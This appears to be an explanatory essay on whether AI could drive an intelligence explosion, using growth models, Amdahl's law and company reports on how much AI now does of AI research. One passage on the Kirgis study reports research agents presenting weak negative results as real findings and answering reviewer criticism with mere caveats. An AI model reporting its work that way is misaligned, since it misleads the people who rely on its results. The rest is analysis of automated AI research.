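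Even a perfect ranking wouldn't be enough to show exponential growth, because that also requires meaningful units. Suppose four successive machines score 10, 20, 40 and 80 on some test, doubling each time. If the testers relabelled those scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, the order would be the same but the growth would be linear. Chollet's argument has the same problem, because whether physics has advanced at a steady pace depends on how we count discoveries.

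Some measures of intelligence have a maximum, so intelligence as they define it can't explode. In the usual version of Legg and Hutter's formula, the weights add up to at most 1 and the total reward in each environment is at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. If we follow Barack and Jaegle and measure intelligence by success at tasks, the maximum is succeeding 100% of the time. A machine might still score far higher than people on either measure, but its score would level off.

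Speed is another candidate. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. A simulated researcher who ran 1,000 times faster would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. They would get far more done, but they still couldn't solve a problem that they couldn't solve with unlimited time at normal speed.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its argument on total cognitive labour, the combined mental work of people and AI systems. It says that research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. Once AI systems do about as much cognitive labour as people, the total should then grow much faster, perhaps fast enough for a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

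In a simple example with invented numbers, people do 100 units of work, growing by 4% a year, and AI does 1 unit, growing tenfold each year. In the first year, the total rises by only 13%, from 101 to 114. In the second it rises by 83%, to about 208, and in the third it more than quintuples, to about 1,112. Total growth speeds up because AI goes from a tiny share of the work to most of it, even though each part's growth rate stays the same.

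The quantity in this argument belongs to people and AI together, and no machine has to be a brilliant designer. The argument assumes that AI can replace human work unit for unit, which may be false if some of the work still needs a person. The growth in AI labour could also come simply from companies buying more computers. The total would then rise very quickly without machines designing better machines, as Good described.

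### A simple growth rule

Let S be the quantity that is supposed to explode. A common way to describe its growth is:

dS/dt = S^r

The left side is how fast S is growing at time t. The number r determines how much that speed depends on the level S has already reached. If S doubles, the speed of growth rises by a factor of about 1.4 when r is 0.5, 2 when r is 1, and 2.8 when r is 1.5. If S is 1 at the start, the solutions are:

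- r = 0.5: S = (1 + t/2)²
- r = 1: S = e^t, where e is about 2.718
- r = 1.5: S = 1 ÷ (1 − t/2)²

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When r is 1, S takes the same time to double each time, about 0.69 units. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The first takes about 0.59 units, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Infinitely many of these doublings take only 2 units in total, so S becomes infinite after 2 units.

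Nothing real becomes infinite, so a process with r above 1 must eventually stop following the rule. Such a process can also be slow. If S starts out growing by 5% a year, one unit of time is 20 years, so when r is 1.5, S doesn't diverge for 40 years.

The rule is the same whatever S belongs to. For Good, S might be the latest machine's ability to design machines, and we would need to know how much faster a machine twice as able could make further improvements. For Chollet, S would be the problem-solving ability of a whole civilisation, so we would need to measure people, tools, laboratories and factories together, including the slow parts that a test of one machine would miss. The two versions of S could easily have different values of r.

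But attributing S to civilisation doesn't limit r. Chollet's conclusion depends on his separate claim that civilisation makes linear progress, which would mean r is 0. If world economic output is a better measure, and it grows by a constant percentage, then r is 1. Vinding says the growth rate of the world economy has at times risen rapidly. A growth rate that rises as the economy gets bigger would mean an r above 1, so civilisation may already have had such periods. However, Vinding thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that another is coming.

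The value of r can also change when machines take over work from people. Suppose the speed of progress is N × √S, where N is the number of researchers and S is the quality of their tools. If N stays at 1, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes longer than the last. If AI systems can do the researchers' work, so that N rises in proportion to S, the speed of progress becomes proportional to S^1.5 and each doubling takes less time than the last. In both cases the ability belongs to the whole research system, and no single mind in it has to be a genius.

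Progress would instead continue at a constant speed, however clever the researchers became, if every improvement had to wait for an experiment that nobody could speed up or run in parallel. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that experimental verification is a bottleneck, and derives a limit on the speedup that extra intelligence can bring.

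Chollet's supporters therefore need to show that something like this will keep limiting AI research after machines take over the thinking, while Good's supporters need to show that machines can do or avoid every step that would otherwise hold the research back. The record of progress by people and their tools is limited evidence for either side, because people did most of the thinking behind nearly all of it.

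## Who improves AI in the laboratories today

AI companies now use AI to develop better AI, so their laboratories are a useful place to check Good's argument about machines that design machines. Most of a new model's improvement might come from the model before it, or from a whole laboratory of people, models and computers. The public evidence is thin. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. The paper also warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

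### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The 80% is a share of the lines that go into Anthropic's working products. Anthropic's leaders have cited 90% or more, a figure that also includes scripts and experimental code. People didn't write all of the remaining code, because other software generates some of it automatically.

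The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. This calculation is rough, but it shows that AI's share can rise from almost nothing to 80% without people writing less. Some of Claude's code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, it made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

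Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI and explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

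Anthropic describes AL4 as work that Claude "leads". By August 2026, such work made up 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The 26% is easy to misread, because in ordinary speech we would probably say that the person who sets and supervises a task is leading it. Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages, which may not show how much direction people gave.

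OpenAI instead compares its agents' running time with human working time. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, whatever the agent achieves. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

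The agents still needed a good deal of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also says that people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

### Why a share of code is not a share of research

Writing code is only one part of AI research. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Epoch AI argues that an existing classification of occupations is too vague to track automation, citing tasks such as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's own list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them.

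OpenAI used this list to sort the text its coding agents produced. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the text. That fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities. But the amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a one-sentence decision to abandon a project may make thousands of lines of code useless.

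Time is a better measure than text, but it has a similar problem. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers said that coming up with hypotheses is fast and implementing them is slow, but that both are crucial. AI could therefore take over most of the hours in a project that still depends on a few hours of human thought.

If building takes 40% of a laboratory's time and AI does 80% of the building instantly, the laboratory saves 32% of its time and works about 1.5 times faster. Someone who mistook 80% of the code for 80% of the research would expect it to work five times faster.

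Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its work differ. Its engineers merge eight times as much code, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, 130 of its research staff estimated how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

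The last estimate is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion because it is about the pace of research rather than the amount of output, but it is still the company's own judgement. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like the one of Anthropic's staff. METR also thinks the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

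### The bottleneck arithmetic

When one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the pace of the whole. In computing, this is Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that was spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If that part becomes instant, p/s is zero and only the other parts take any time.

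| Share of the original time that speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI does a fixed 80% of the work instantly, the whole job can go at most five times faster. At 99%, the limit is 100 times. So if AI does its part instantly, the last few percentage points matter a great deal. But if AI is only ten times faster than people, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster, however much of it AI takes over.

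The law also helps explain how the amount of code could rise eightfold while research becomes less than twice as fast. If coding really were eight times faster and nothing else had changed, research as a whole would be twice as fast only if coding had originally taken 57% of the time. A smaller speed-up would mean that coding had taken a smaller share.

The share of a project's time that each task takes can change. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 80 for building and running experiments and 20 for choosing them and judging the results. If AI cuts the 80 hours to 8, the project takes 28 hours. Choosing and judging then take up 71% of the time instead of 20%, although people still spend 20 hours on them. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

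AI can also give people new work. If they have to spend 12 hours checking the AI's code, the project takes 40 hours and is only 2.5 times faster than originally. Anthropic says human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. Claude now checks every proposed change too. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website. If a checker like this reduced the 12 hours to 4, the project would take 32 hours and be about 3.1 times faster.

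Amdahl's law therefore gives a limit only for a particular division of labour. The limit rises if AI takes over some of the judging, if the laboratory drops a step, or if more people can share the remaining work.

Anthropic argues that research would speed up even if Claude never became good at choosing what to study. It says most progress in AI comes from small improvements, and that people could spend their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that sets the direction. It calls the result "compounding acceleration". Anthropic seems right that research would speed up, but the speedup wouldn't compound if the human share stayed fixed. If people kept 5% of the original work, research could become at most 20 times faster. In the growth rule, this would multiply the speed of progress without raising r. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep reducing the human share,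 or people would have to get faster at the work left to them.

A twentyfold speed-up would still fit two decades of research into one year, but some of that year may be spent waiting for computers. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, which may partly explain the increase. According to the forum post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, AI might be as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster, but research wouldn't necessarily go five times faster, because it depends on more than labour.

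### Research with and without a score

AI agents do best when someone gives them a number to improve. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the program was to begin with, so nobody should expect real training to become 52 times faster.

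In another experiment, agents investigated whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% after a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

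The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. Two people working a 40-hour week put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People also chose the problem and decided how to score the results, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, the agents did much more than follow instructions, because nobody told them which ideas to try.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without a score. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, computers for experiments and full internet access. The original researchers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

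The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made little progress on the questions. The reviewers gave the agents' two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and clearly rejected both. The agents suggested much the same ideas as the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings.

They also managed their time and money badly. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get feedback from other AI systems. These AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and failed to do anything useful about the problems.

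This is a small study, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues had reasons not to use anonymous peer review. Someone can submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes, and the reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. One repeat of the Kirgis study, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own harness, had nearly all the same problems, so the first harness probably wasn't the main cause.

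The results make it harder for Anthropic to dismiss the human contribution as rare flashes of inspiration. The agents failed at ordinary decisions, such as whether a dataset was good enough and when to start again, not for lack of a revolutionary idea. They succeeded at supervising a stronger model partly because people had turned an open problem into one that could be scored, just as the Lean proof checker lets a mathematical AI check its proofs.

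Newer models may be better at these decisions. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed a model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the person had done. In November 2025, the suggestion from Anthropic's best model was judged better 51% of the time. By April 2026, the suggestion from its best model was judged better 64% of the time.

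However, Anthropic chose these moments because the person could have done better. In 127 other cases where the person's next step was already good, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the first set and 20% of the second would win about 42% overall. Nobody knows whether real research has that mixture of good and bad decisions, so 42% isn't an estimate of how the model compares with a researcher. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because Anthropic compared its models on the same cases.

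### What would show who does the improving

If Good is right, people should become unnecessary as AI takes over more of the work, and progress would depend mainly on how good the models are and how many computers they run on. If Chollet is right, the pace should depend increasingly on whatever hasn't been automated, and better models alone should make less and less difference. People's share of the hours could fall close to zero on either view, so we can't use that share to decide which is right.

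A more useful figure would be how much faster a laboratory makes progress with people than without them. To measure it, a company could give agents two similar sets of projects with the same models, computers and time. Researchers would direct one set as usual and leave the agents alone with the other. Suppose the company then measured how much each set improved its next model:

| Improvement with people | Improvement without people | Ratio | What it would mean |
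|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | People are still an important part of what improves AI |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | People make no difference |
| 10 | 12 | 0.8 | People are holding the agents back |

The ratio could stay at 5 even if people did only 1% of the work, as long as they made the decisions the rest depended on. Chollet would expect it to stay well above 1, whereas Good's argument requires it to fall to about 1. The test would have to cover everything from choosing the projects to judging the results, since people who do either are still directing the research. It would also have to last long enough for bad decisions to matter. An agent might work well by itself for a week only because someone had chosen a good problem the week before.

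Even a ratio of 1 wouldn't mean a single model was improving itself. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and they relied on shared code, tools and computers. A laboratory with no people could fulfil Good's prediction and still be a system of many parts. Barack and Jaegle would probably credit the whole system with the ability to improve AI. An individualist could reply that the models did all the thinking. To measure one model's contribution, researchers would have to change that model and keep the rest of the laboratory the same.

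No company has published a comparison of this kind. Anthropic plans to keep reporting how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power, but none of these directly measures how quickly research advances. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose further measures, including the capital share of spending on AI research, which is the share that goes on things like computers instead of people's pay. This share would probably rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if the same researchers ran larger experiments.

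Outside investigators with access to a company's records could do better. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.
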